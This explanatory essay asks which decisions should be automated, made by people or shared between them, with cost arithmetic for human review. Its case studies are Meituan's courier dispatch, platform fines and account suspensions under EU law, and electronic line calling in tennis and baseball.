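# Which decisions should be made by machines, by people or by both

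## Three ways to share a decision and four tests for choosing between them

Organisations hand many routine decisions to computers. Software blocks suspicious card payments before the customer has left the till and filters spam from email. Employers, courts and hospitals use scores from statistical models when they decide whom to interview, release or treat. Deciding which decisions to hand over, and how completely, is a problem for managers and lawmakers as much as for engineers. Psychologists were already arguing in the 1940s, before most of this technology existed, over whether a table of past outcomes could predict a patient's future better than a clinician who had met the patient.

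A decision can be fully automated, fully human or machine-aided. A fully automated decision takes effect without any person considering the individual case. For example, people design a spam filter and may audit it, but nobody checks a message before the filter deletes it. In a fully human decision, such as a jury's verdict, people decide without a machine's recommendation or ranking. In a machine-aided decision, a machine advises, sorts or decides some cases, and a person decides the others or has the last word.

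Machine-aided decisions take three forms. The machine may advise while a person decides, as when a satnav suggests a route and the driver picks one. The machine may decide the easy cases and pass on the rest. A lender's software, for example, may approve the clear applications and send the borderline ones to a loan officer. Or the machine may decide everything while a person hears appeals, as with a speeding ticket that a camera triggers and the driver can contest. In this third form, the person reviews only the decisions that someone contests, so any other wrong decisions stand. If hardly anyone knows they can appeal, the process is close to fully automated.

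### Where the question came from

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the problem its modern form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He considered only decisions that depend on a simple outcome, such as whether a prisoner on parole will offend again, and asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts that outcome better from the same data. By then researchers had run about 20 such comparisons. The formula did as well or better in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, interests and personal details. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record matched the counsellors for female students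 and beat them for male students.

Grove later gathered 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two were about level in 64, and the clinician was clearly ahead in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula did this well even though the clinicians had more information in most of the studies. Years of experience made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

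Recht (2025) explains this finding and its limits in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. These studies judge predictions by their average success over many cases. If a fraction *q* of a group of people with identical data reoffends, and forecasts are scored by squared error, the average penalty for forecasting a probability *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the group's own rate. A formula built on past counts estimates that rate directly, and a clinician working from the same data can at best match the formula.

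The obvious exception is a clinician who knows something the data leave out. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg will predict a night at home. Meehl accepted this and proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception. That is a demanding standard for an override, a person's decision to depart from the machine's recommendation, but it is hard to think of a fairer one.

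This does not make the formula the right choice for every decision. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht adds that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that the effect on the person whose case is being decided matters more to them than the average effect.

Meehl had compared two pure alternatives. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system might collect and analyse data by itself but leave the choice to an operator. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing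 some of it. A pilot who monitors the autopilot instead of flying the aircraft has a different job and can make different mistakes. These levels of automation became a standard tool of engineering design, though Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that they predict enough to help anyone design or run a highly automated system.

In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, the information-systems professor Vasant Dhar (2016) places each decision on a map whose axes are how far the best available system beats chance and how serious each error is. An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", divides the map. The more serious the errors, the more predictable the problem must be before a machine should decide alone. Spam filters make many mistakes, but each does little harm. Dhar put diabetes prediction, as it stood in 2016, on the human side of the line because a missed case can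 lead to the loss of a limb and the best systems still produced too many false positives and false negatives.

### The four tests

Dhar's map leaves out how much time there is to decide, how many decisions there are and what the people affected want. Together, four tests cover these factors and accuracy.

Speed is how soon a decision must be made to be useful. A fraud check on a card payment is of little use the next morning, when the thief has the goods. But faster is not always better, because the facts a judgement needs may not exist yet when a machine makes it, as Susser (2022) points out in *Decision Time*. Susser imagines a message in which one person threatens to kill another. Later posts reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. A filter that blocks the message within a split second lacks that context.

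Scale is how many decisions there are and how much each depends on the others. No email provider could hire enough people to check every incoming message for spam. Assigning food deliveries is difficult for a different reason. Giving one courier an order changes who is free for the next, so a dispatcher cannot assign orders one at a time.

Precision is how closely and consistently decisions match a right answer that somebody can check. (Machine-learning engineers use the word more narrowly.) For example, a car was either over the speed limit or not, and a well-calibrated camera will measure this more consistently than a police officer judging by eye. A comparison like Meehl's is impossible for a literary prize, because there is no right answer to check the judges' choice against.

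The value of human judgement is how much speed, money or accuracy people would give up to have a person decide. A driver caught by a speed camera may accept its reading but still want a magistrate to hear that a passenger was in labour, and may be happy to wait weeks for the hearing.

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, reaches a similar sorting by conceptual argument. Full automation suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions in which a mistake does little harm, while complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a person's participation. The tests agree in these cases. A decision is much harder to place when it must be made within seconds but people badly want a person to make it, and weighing the need for speed against that preference requires a common unit.

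### Two reasons for wanting a person

People value human judgement for two reasons. Some trust a person to decide better, while others want a person to decide regardless of accuracy. Better software can persuade only the first group.

Surveys suggest that trust explains much of the preference for human deciders in everyday matters. For Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch asked about 4,000 people to choose between a human and an algorithm in one of four situations, ranging from a coffee-shop gift card to a traffic fine. When respondents knew nothing about accuracy, 65% chose the human. When the two were equally accurate, the choices split almost evenly, so much of the initial preference looks like a guess about who makes fewer mistakes. Higher stakes moved people slightly towards the human, with 56.4% choosing the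 algorithm for the gift card and 56% choosing the human for the traffic fine. Support for the algorithm was stronger in Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop*, where 292 participants in an online prediction task preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time. Algorithm aversion, the preference for a human decision-maker even where the machine is at least as accurate, is evidently not universal.

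It is stronger for some kinds of work. In a study described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about a total of 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it stood in 2025, and 58% when respondents imagined an AI that outperformed people at lower cost. They still opposed automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the machine. Asking about whole occupations is imprecise, since a therapist's week includes scheduling as well as therapy, and respondents had nothing at stake when judging an imaginary machine. Still, the refusals are consistent with *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI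 proved beneficial.

Researchers can measure how strongly people prefer a human decision-maker by offering them trade-offs. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes an experiment in which 987 US participants chose between a public servant and an AI program for decisions on welfare claims. The public servant took eight weeks. The AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Among participants answering from their own point of view, lost accuracy mattered about twice as much as gained speed (coefficients of 0.40 and 0.19). Welfare claimants, who had the most to lose, were more averse to the AI than other people, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. Since the AI was always less accurate, the experiment cannot separate distrust of the AI from a preference for a human as such.

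### Adding up the costs

Money is a crude common unit, but it allows a single sum for each arrangement:

*total cost = labour and computing + delay + (error rate × cost of an error) − value of a person's involvement*

The best arrangement is the one with the lowest total. Dhar's two axes reappear in the third term. Trust in a person's accuracy also belongs there, where evidence can confirm or refute it. The last term should include only the preference for having a person decide regardless of accuracy. Including trust in both terms counts it twice. If there are two kinds of error, such as missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer, each needs its own rate and its own estimate of the harm it causes. When decisions depend on one another, the total has to cover the whole batch.

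The same reasoning gives a rule for human review, in which a person reconsiders a decision that a machine has already made. Suppose an error costs $200, a review costs $4 and reviewers catch 70% of errors. If the machine has a chance *p* of being wrong, a review saves on average 0.7 × $200 × *p*, or $140 × *p*. That exceeds the $4 cost only when *p* is above 4/140, about 2.9%. A review saves an average of $1.40 when the chance of error is 1%, and $14 when it is 10%.

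This example of an online shop that handles refund claims uses invented figures. The machine gets 5% of claims wrong overall, with a 1% chance of error on four-fifths of the claims and a 21% chance on the remaining fifth. Computing costs 10 cents a claim. Having a person handle a claim also causes a delay that costs $1, which raises the threshold for review from 2.9% to about 3.6%. Staff who decide claims from scratch cost $8 a claim and get 3% wrong.

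| Arrangement | Labour and computing | Delay | Errors | Total before the value of a person's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | $0.10 | $0.00 | $10.00 | $10.10 |
| Machine decides, person reviews the riskiest fifth | $0.90 | $0.20 | $4.12 | $5.22 |
| Machine decides, person reviews every claim | $4.10 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $8.10 |
| Fully human | $8.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $15.00 |

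Reviewing every claim leaves the fewest errors, but it is not the best choice because reviewers spend most of their time on claims that were fine. Having people decide every claim costs $9.78 more per claim than having them review the riskiest fifth. It would be the right choice only if customers valued a person's decision on every claim that much more than a person's review of the doubtful ones, and few would for a broken toaster.

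*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the reviewer's errors to the cost of a handover, which becomes the cost of the review plus the reviewer's error rate times the cost of an error. With the same $4 review and $200 error, handing a case over lowers the expected cost when the machine's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than two percentage points. If review were free, the rule would be the one in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which is to pass the case on whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. "Drift" here means that people's reliability changes over time, so a case worth passing on one month may not be worth passing on the next.

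All these rules need an estimate of the machine's chance of error in each case, and an estimate that is sound on average can fail where errors do the most harm. Singh and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets in which the more harmful outcome was the rarer one, including a set of 284,807 transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They used conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. A system can meet that target overall even if its sets contain the right answer in 96% of ordinary cases and under 1% of rare ones. Calibrating the method separately for each class raised the rate for the rare class by 61.7 percentage points on average. In their scheme, the machine decides a case only if the set contains exactly one answer, and a person decides the rest.

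The 70% catch rate is the less reliable assumption. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, accepting a machine's output when their own information should have led them to reject it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. If reviewers caught only 35% of errors, the threshold in the first example would double to 5.7%. Reviewers also change correct decisions to wrong ones. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting people adjust recommendations made them more willing to use the algorithm but made the resulting decisions less accurate. If reviewers catch 70% of errors but wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, review is worthwhile only when the machine's error rate is above about 4.2%. An organisation can measure both rates by slipping cases with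 known answers into the reviewers' queue.

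## Food delivery: assigning orders and routing couriers

When someone orders a meal through an app, the delivery company has to choose a courier. Couriers often carry several orders at once, so the choice also depends on the sequence in which each courier would visit the restaurants and customers. The company has to choose quickly, before its information about where the couriers are goes out of date. A bad choice usually does no more harm than delaying a meal, and few customers care whether a person or a computer chose the courier.

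The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of orders. A courier with *k* orders has 2*k* stops, which could come in (2*k*)! sequences. But the courier must collect each meal before delivering it, which halves the number of sequences once for each order. That leaves (2*k*)!/2^*k* sequences, or 6 for two orders, 90 for three, 2,520 for four and 113,400 for five. An experienced courier can dismiss most of these at a glance and may well find a good one.

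Choosing the courier is harder, because each assignment affects the choices for the other orders. Suppose Ana is 2 minutes from the first restaurant and 3 minutes from the second, while Ben is 4 minutes from the first and 12 from the second. A dispatcher who assigns the orders in turn gives the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for a total of 14 minutes. Swapping the couriers cuts the total to 7 minutes. With ten orders and five couriers, there are about 9.8 million ways to assign the orders, not counting the possible routes.

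The Chinese company Meituan delivers more than 60 million orders a day, according to Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024) in *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*. About 20 million of them come in the lunch peak. If the peak lasts two hours, that is roughly 2,800 orders a second, and assigning them by hand at 20 seconds each would take about 56,000 dispatchers. Meituan has five million couriers and could conceivably hire that many dispatchers, but they would do the job badly because they would all be competing for the same couriers. Giving each dispatcher a small district would prevent this, but then nobody could see when the best courier for an order was just across the boundary.

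### How Meituan's system works

Meituan began with human dispatchers. It replaced them with software that assigned orders one at a time, which repeated the mistake of the dispatcher who sent Ana to the nearer restaurant. As orders increased, this became too slow and the service got worse. The next version assigned orders in batches within each area. It was fast enough, but its assignments also got worse as volume grew. Since 2019 the software has matched orders with couriers across a whole city every 30 seconds. It has to finish in under 10 seconds because the couriers keep moving while it calculates.

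Assigning orders in batches makes some of them wait briefly, which can help. In *Data-Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery*, a simulation built on Meituan's data, deliberately postponing some assignments cut costs by 12% compared with standard methods.

For each promising pairing of an order and a courier, the software first plans the courier's route with the new order added. It sorts the courier's orders by when they are due and inserts their stops one by one wherever they fit best. Then it tries moving the delivery that is furthest behind schedule earlier in the route and the one with the most time to spare later. In 97% of cases this finds the best possible route within 10 milliseconds. At busy times the software plans more than 48.3 million routes a minute.

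At first, engineers defined the "best" route by a formula based on distance and lateness, but couriers did not always ride that way. A plan that the courier ignores is a poor basis for deciding who should get the next order. Liang and colleagues therefore estimate couriers' preferences from their past trips. Each route *r* has a cost *g*(*r*), a weighted sum of its distance, time, complexity and fit with the courier's habits. The chance that a courier takes it is

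*P*(*r*) = e^(−*g*(*r*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of e^(−*g*) over all candidate routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A route that costs one unit more than another is about 2.7 times less likely. The software adjusts the weights to make the routes that couriers really took as probable as possible.

Kitchens add uncertainty, since one slow restaurant can delay every other meal in the courier's bag. The software draws many possible preparation times for each restaurant and works out how late the deliveries would be in each case. It then combines the average with the average of the worst cases. For lateness alone, the formula is

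*score = (1 − α) × average lateness + α × average lateness in the worst cases*

and a lower score is better. Suppose one courier would be 2 minutes late on average and 10 minutes late in the worst cases, while another would be 3 and 5 minutes late. If α is 0.1, the scores are 2.8 and 3.2 and the first courier gets the order. If α is 0.2, they are 3.6 and 3.4 and the second courier gets it. The software reconsiders α every half-hour and tends to raise it at lunchtime and in extreme weather, when delays spread more easily. The full score also covers other goals, such as the extra distance the courier would have to ride.

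The last step is matching orders to couriers. If each courier took one order, matching 1,000 orders to 1,000 couriers would involve about a million possible pairs. At noon a courier may take up to five orders, which raises the number of combinations to around 1,000⁶, or a billion billion. No known method reliably finds the best answer in seconds, so the software looks for a good one. It assigns orders in rounds, giving each courier at most one order per round, because a fast exact method exists for one-to-one matching. It chooses which orders to assign first with a model trained on solutions from a slower, more thorough program. In tests on data from 2021, this approach improved assignments by 5% to 10%, and by more when there were more orders.

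### How much the software saves

Liang and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2022 the average delivery time fell by 20.96% and the distance a courier travelled per order fell by 23.77%, from about 2 km to 1.5 km. They estimate the saving at about $0.23 billion a year, mostly or wholly in payments to couriers. That is about one cent per order at 60 million orders a day.

Twenty of the 23 authors work for Meituan, and the headline figures are the company's own before-and-after estimates. Much else changed over those three years, including a doubling of peak-season orders. When orders are closer together, the next restaurant tends to be nearer, whatever software the company uses. The system that Meituan replaced in 2019 was also automatic, so the figures compare newer software with older software and do not measure how much better a machine is than a human dispatcher.

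Meituan also ran controlled trials, which are more convincing but found much smaller improvements. In nine cities, adjusting α to conditions cut travel distance by 1.20% and raised the share of deliveries on time by 0.27 percentage points. In five cities, automatically rebalancing the system's goals cut distance by 0.92% and raised the on-time share by 0.33 points. Each trial tested one improvement to a system that was already running, so the effect of the whole system is probably greater than 1%, but I would be surprised if it were 23.77%.

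### What couriers and managers still decide

The planned route is only a forecast, because couriers choose their own sequence of stops. They may know that a lift is broken or that a back gate saves five minutes, which is the kind of knowledge in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. Meituan's engineers have tried to capture some of this knowledge. They interviewed experienced couriers, watched them work, and found that the couriers combined orders more flexibly than a rule about nearby addresses would allow. The engineers then trained a model on those couriers' delivery records, and the software now uses it to suggest which orders to combine.

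Couriers can also change who delivers an order. The software assigns orders more than half an hour before they are delivered, on average, and a lot can go wrong in that time. Every minute it looks for uncollected orders that another courier could deliver more efficiently and proposes a switch, which either courier can refuse. A courier in difficulty can also request one. Couriers decline 30% of reassignments, and about 1% of all orders end up with a new courier this way. In a two-week trial in ten cities, switching couriers shortened delivery of the affected orders by over a minute on average. Getting both couriers' consent is practical here because so few orders need a switch.

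Managers decide what the software should aim for. For example, they can give more weight to punctuality at the expense of couriers' efficiency. During the pandemic, when couriers were scarce, Meituan set the system to prioritize completing orders, even if they were late. The company also stopped letting couriers refuse orders when it considered the refusal irresponsible.

A courier's freedom to refuse an order means little if the platform penalizes refusals. Human Rights Watch researchers Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that platform drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Such penalties also leave the dispatch software with less information about which assignments are bad, because drivers are afraid to refuse them.

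### Pay and late-delivery fines

The reasons for automating dispatch do not apply to fines, pay and suspensions, even though companies can easily automate these too, because the software that assigns orders also records who was late. A fine can wait until tomorrow, and one courier's fine does not depend on another's. Someone also has to work out who was at fault for the delay, and a timestamp is not enough to determine that.

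Chinese couriers complained about this for years. They told Seow and Zhang (2021) that they were blamed for delays and that complaining was useless. Meituan replied that it estimated each journey time in four ways, allowed the longest estimate plus a buffer, and let couriers contest unfair fines. Couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid losing their fee, according to the Chinese news report *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (甬派, 2026). Software that learns from past trips may then treat the times of these dangerous rides as normal.

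According to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026), Meituan stopped fining one group of its couriers for late deliveries in 2022, and in December 2024 it began testing a points card for the rest, like the one for driving licences. On 26 November 2026 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions announced that Meituan and its rival Taobao Shangou had abolished late-delivery fines altogether. This was part of a wider set of agreements on algorithms and work rules, covering 18 delivery, haulage and ride-hailing platforms and more than 25 million workers. Under these agreements, people are to replace software in the main role of deciding who was at fault. The ride-hailing company T3, for instance, promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours.

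In some of the cities that tried it, ending the fines raised the rate of late deliveries by only about 0.8%, while complaints fell by 12%, 甬派 reports. Without a comparison with similar cities these figures are weak evidence, but they give no sign that punctuality depended on fines. One courier said that red lights no longer made him panic. Another, who was rarely late anyway, would have preferred an extra five or ten minutes per delivery. Meituan has added some time for traffic lights, according to 云飞 (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*, and it now logs couriers off after 12 hours of work. Under the points card, however, a courier who is late too often must still take training or stop receiving orders for a while, and couriers paid by the delivery lose income as a result.

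Whether to pay couriers for waiting is a separate decision from which courier to send. In September 2026 a court in Turin ruled that Glovo, a delivery company based in Barcelona, must pay a courier's waiting time as work, according to QuiFinanza's *Glovo, una sentenza stabilisce che l'attesa va retribuita* (2026). The ruling leaves the choice of courier to the software but may change what the software should minimise, because a company that doesn't pay for waiting has little financial reason to avoid sending couriers to slow restaurants.

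### Suspending a courier's account

Suspension is the most serious of these decisions because it cuts off a courier's income at once, and it depends heavily on context. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for couriers who missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Workers who never got their accounts back may have been harder to survey, so the true share of mistakes could be lower. Even a much lower share would justify having a person review suspensions under the rule in the previous section.

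Italy's data-protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary. The 2021 fine was €2.6 million, in a case covering 19,000 couriers, according to PYMNTS. GRC World Forums reports that the authority found Foodinho had no procedure for couriers to reach a person or contest an algorithm's decision, such as one that excluded them from work.

The second investigation began after a courier died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while delivering for the company, and Glovo's system sent his account a standard deactivation message. Garante Privacy's ruling, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), records Foodinho's explanation that an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it. The list of permitted reasons did not include death, so the employee chose "other", and the system then sent the message automatically, even though a person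 had made the decision to close the account.

Under the ordinary procedure described in the ruling, Foodinho suspended the account of any courier it suspected of fraud or another breach and emailed the courier, who had six days to reply. Staff considered any reply, but a courier who missed the deadline received a termination letter. For simpler matters, such as an expired document or too much undeposited cash, the system sent the blocking notice automatically and staff checked the courier's response before unblocking the account. In 2022 the company deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861.

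Foodinho also gave each courier a score from 0 to 5. In Florence, 45% of the score depended on the number of orders delivered, 33% on customer ratings, 17% on working at busy times and 5% on missed shifts. The company stretched the scores in each city to fill the whole scale, so a courier with a 4 would drop to 0 if that was the lowest score in the city.

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million for violations affecting more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The authority found that the company still lacked the required provision for human intervention, and that its messages did not tell couriers they could contest a block or deactivation. Foodinho now has to rewrite those messages and have trained staff verify the algorithms' decisions. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre,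 the company did not contest these measures, paid a reduced fine and got another 90 days to comply.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), similarly lets software keep assigning orders but requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. These rules protect self-employed couriers as well as employees.

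Platforms must tell workers what their automated monitoring records and why. They may not collect data while workers are off duty, or process data about private conversations or emotional state. They must also disclose the main factors in automated decisions and the weight of each. Foodinho's couriers, for example, would be entitled to know how much each main factor counts toward their scores.

Under the directive's rules on human oversight, platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. They must also have enough competent staff with the authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but the directive sets no minimum time for considering a case, so an employee who approves a hundred suspensions an hour might still meet the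 requirements as written.

Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and can discuss it with a contact person. For a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a human review, the platform has two weeks to reply. It must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights or, if it cannot, pay compensation.

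Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. According to Haász (2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, and about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft the day before the deadline. Some regulators have acted without such laws. In August 2026, for example, the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

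Platforms defend their systems as efficient and flexible. Taobao Shangou told 甬派 that bonuses and better grouping of orders would keep deliveries efficient without fines. Foodinho told the Italian inspectors that it never deactivated couriers for refusing orders, and that they could cancel a shift without penalty up to a minute before it began. These are good arguments for automatic dispatch, which lets a company cope with couriers who come and go as they please, but they don't justify letting software close an account.

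Having people decide would also cost little. If an employee spent 15 minutes on each of Foodinho's 6,369 deactivations, the work would take about 1,600 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Reviewing the 53,861 blocks the same way would take about eight more people. For many of those blocks the time would be largely wasted, because software can check an expiry date, but the directive's wording appears to require a person there too. Human review is more useful for accusations of fraud, because the courier may have an explanation that is not in the data.

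## Line calls in tennis and ball-strike calls in baseball

A line call in tennis depends much less on context than a courier's suspension does, because the ball landed either in or out and cameras can show which within seconds. Baseball umpires make a similar decision when the batter does not swing at a pitch. They call a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

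In the 2026 season, leading competitions still shared out these near-identical decisions in different ways.

| Competition | Who makes the call | What happens if a player disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon (tennis) | Cameras and software | Nothing, as line calls are final |
| Roland-Garros (tennis) | Line judges, whom the chair umpire can overrule | The chair umpire can inspect the mark in the clay |
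| Korea Baseball Organization | Cameras and software | Nothing, as calls are final |
| Major League Baseball (MLB) | The umpire | A few players can appeal to the cameras, whose ruling is final |

### How cameras locate a ball

Wimbledon and MLB both use a tracking system called Hawk-Eye. At Wimbledon, about 12 cameras around the court take 340 pictures a second, according to Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point* (2025). The software finds the centre of the ball in each picture, which gives the ball's direction from that camera. It then locates the ball at the point where the directions from several cameras meet. A serve at 200 km/h travels about 16 cm between pictures, so the cameras may miss the bounce, and the software works out where it happened from the ball's path.

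Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 mm in tennis, about a twentieth of the width of the ball. For baseball, league officials have given a median error of 0.17 inches (4.3 mm) and said they were 99% confident of being within 0.48 inches (12 mm). These figures come from Hawk-Eye and a customer, but even if the true errors were twice as large, they would rarely matter. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) covers 474,097 bounces from men's singles matches, of which only 0.7% were within 20 mm of a line. If those close bounces were evenly spread, about one in 800 of all bounces would be within 3.6 mm. Before players could appeal to Hawk-Eye, match officials made the wrong call on about a third of the balls that landed within 20 mm of a line.

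### How tennis officials responded to Hawk-Eye

From 2006, long before Wimbledon replaced its line judges, players at many tournaments could challenge two or three calls a set and kept the challenge if they were right. Almog and colleagues studied how the system affected officials' initial calls.

Hawk-Eye was already recording bounces at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could check both periods against the same standard. They compared 109 matches in which players could not challenge with 589 in which they could, all played between 2005 and 2009 and none on clay. Hawk-Eye had not recorded the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from how play continued. For example, if a ball landed out but the players hit at least three more shots, the officials must have judged it in. Records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed. The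 researchers tested their method on video of 43 matches.

For balls within 100 mm of the line, the officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower once players could challenge calls, after adjusting for distance, speed, the score and the type of match. That is a small change from a rate of about 14%, and it could be due to chance (the standard error is 0.8 points). The result gives no sign that officials became careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes.

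The kind of mistake officials made changed more. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points.

The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is harder to correct. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the challenger normally wins the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start a second argument. Officials also adjusted during matches. After a public reversal, they shifted their calls away from the mistake they had just made, and the shift was stronger when the mistake was a wrong "out". The before-and-after comparison is less reliable because the tournaments in the two periods were mostly different.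 Among tournaments that appeared in both, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

In the unadjusted data, officials got 13.9 of every 100 close calls wrong before challenges were introduced and 12.5 afterwards. Players' challenges corrected 3.4 of those, which left 9.0. Someone who assumed that officials would keep making the same mistakes would have predicted 10.2. The error rate in the first section's cost formula must therefore be the rate under the new arrangement, which may differ from the old one because people respond to being checked. The mix of errors also matters. If a wrong "in" did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out", assuming that officials' mistakes stayed the same would overstate the benefit of challenges.

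Nearly three-quarters of the officials' mistakes on close calls went uncorrected, and even a successful challenge could not restart an interrupted rally. Both are good reasons to use cameras for the original call.

### Wimbledon without line judges

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. *Wimbledon's AI judges receive mixed reviews from players and fans* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the club kept 80 of its 300 line judges to assist the chair umpires and step in if the system fails. The club said its aim was accurate calls, not lower costs. Some fans missed the suspense of players' challenges, but a former Hawk-Eye director said that players were right in only about 30% of them.

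Umpires still decide whether a ball bounced twice or a player touched the net. In 2026, singles players on six courts could request unlimited video reviews of such calls, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon*. These reviews do not cover line calls.

The system failed on Centre Court on 6 July 2025, during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Pavlyuchenkova was a point away from leading 5–4 in the first set when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed long, but the system didn't call it out. Someone had accidentally switched it off on one side of the court for a whole game, according to the club's statement in Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*. It missed three calls in that time, two of which the chair umpire made without realising that the system was off. On the third, the umpire stopped play, consulted the review official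 who monitors the cameras, and ordered the players to replay the point.

The Associated Press reported that the umpire had seen the ball land out, but the tournament had scrapped the procedure for checking a replay. Kartal won the game. "You took the game away from me," Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire, though she later won the match.

Wimbledon had plenty of people available to take over, but they did not know they were needed. The system announces only "out" and "fault", so silence normally means the ball was good, but the system is also silent when it is switched off. An absent line judge would have been much easier to notice. The system also wrongly called "fault" in the middle of a rally that week, according to Burges Salmon's *Fault or future* (2025). The players had to replay that point too, but everyone knew at once that something had gone wrong.

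The club then removed the option of switching off ball tracking by hand, as eNCA's *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder* reports. That prevents the same accident, but not other failures, such as a broken cable. In 2026 the scoreboards began to show "out" and "fault", because spectators had struggled to hear the calls. A blank scoreboard could still mean either that the ball was good or that the system had failed. A light that stays on while the tracking works would help more, as would a rule letting the umpire award the point when the system is down. Umpires would also need practice, because people who seldom call lines may get worse at it, and some may hesitate to contradict a system that is usually right.

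### Line judges at Roland-Garros

Roland-Garros, the French Open, is the only one of the four Grand Slam tournaments that still uses line judges. The French Tennis Federation is proud of how it trains officials and wants to keep line judges as long as possible. But it told LaPresse that players could force a change if they all refused to play without electronic line calling (*Tennis Roland Garros line judges to remain in place until 2026*, 2025).

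Another reason, according to the tournament's director, Amélie Mauresmo, is that electronic calling is not 100% reliable on clay. She repeated this in 2026 after a disputed call cost Casper Ruud a set point against João Fonseca. The umpire inspected the mark and ruled Fonseca's shot in, but the electronic system on television showed it out, according to the Associated Press' *French Open chief Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud controversy* (2026). Ruud lost the set and later the match.

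Machines and line judges both make mistakes, so it is useful to compare how often each is wrong on clay. When asked whether the machine was less reliable than the human eye, Mauresmo said she did not have an answer (Tennis Majors, *The machine is not 100% reliable*, 2026).

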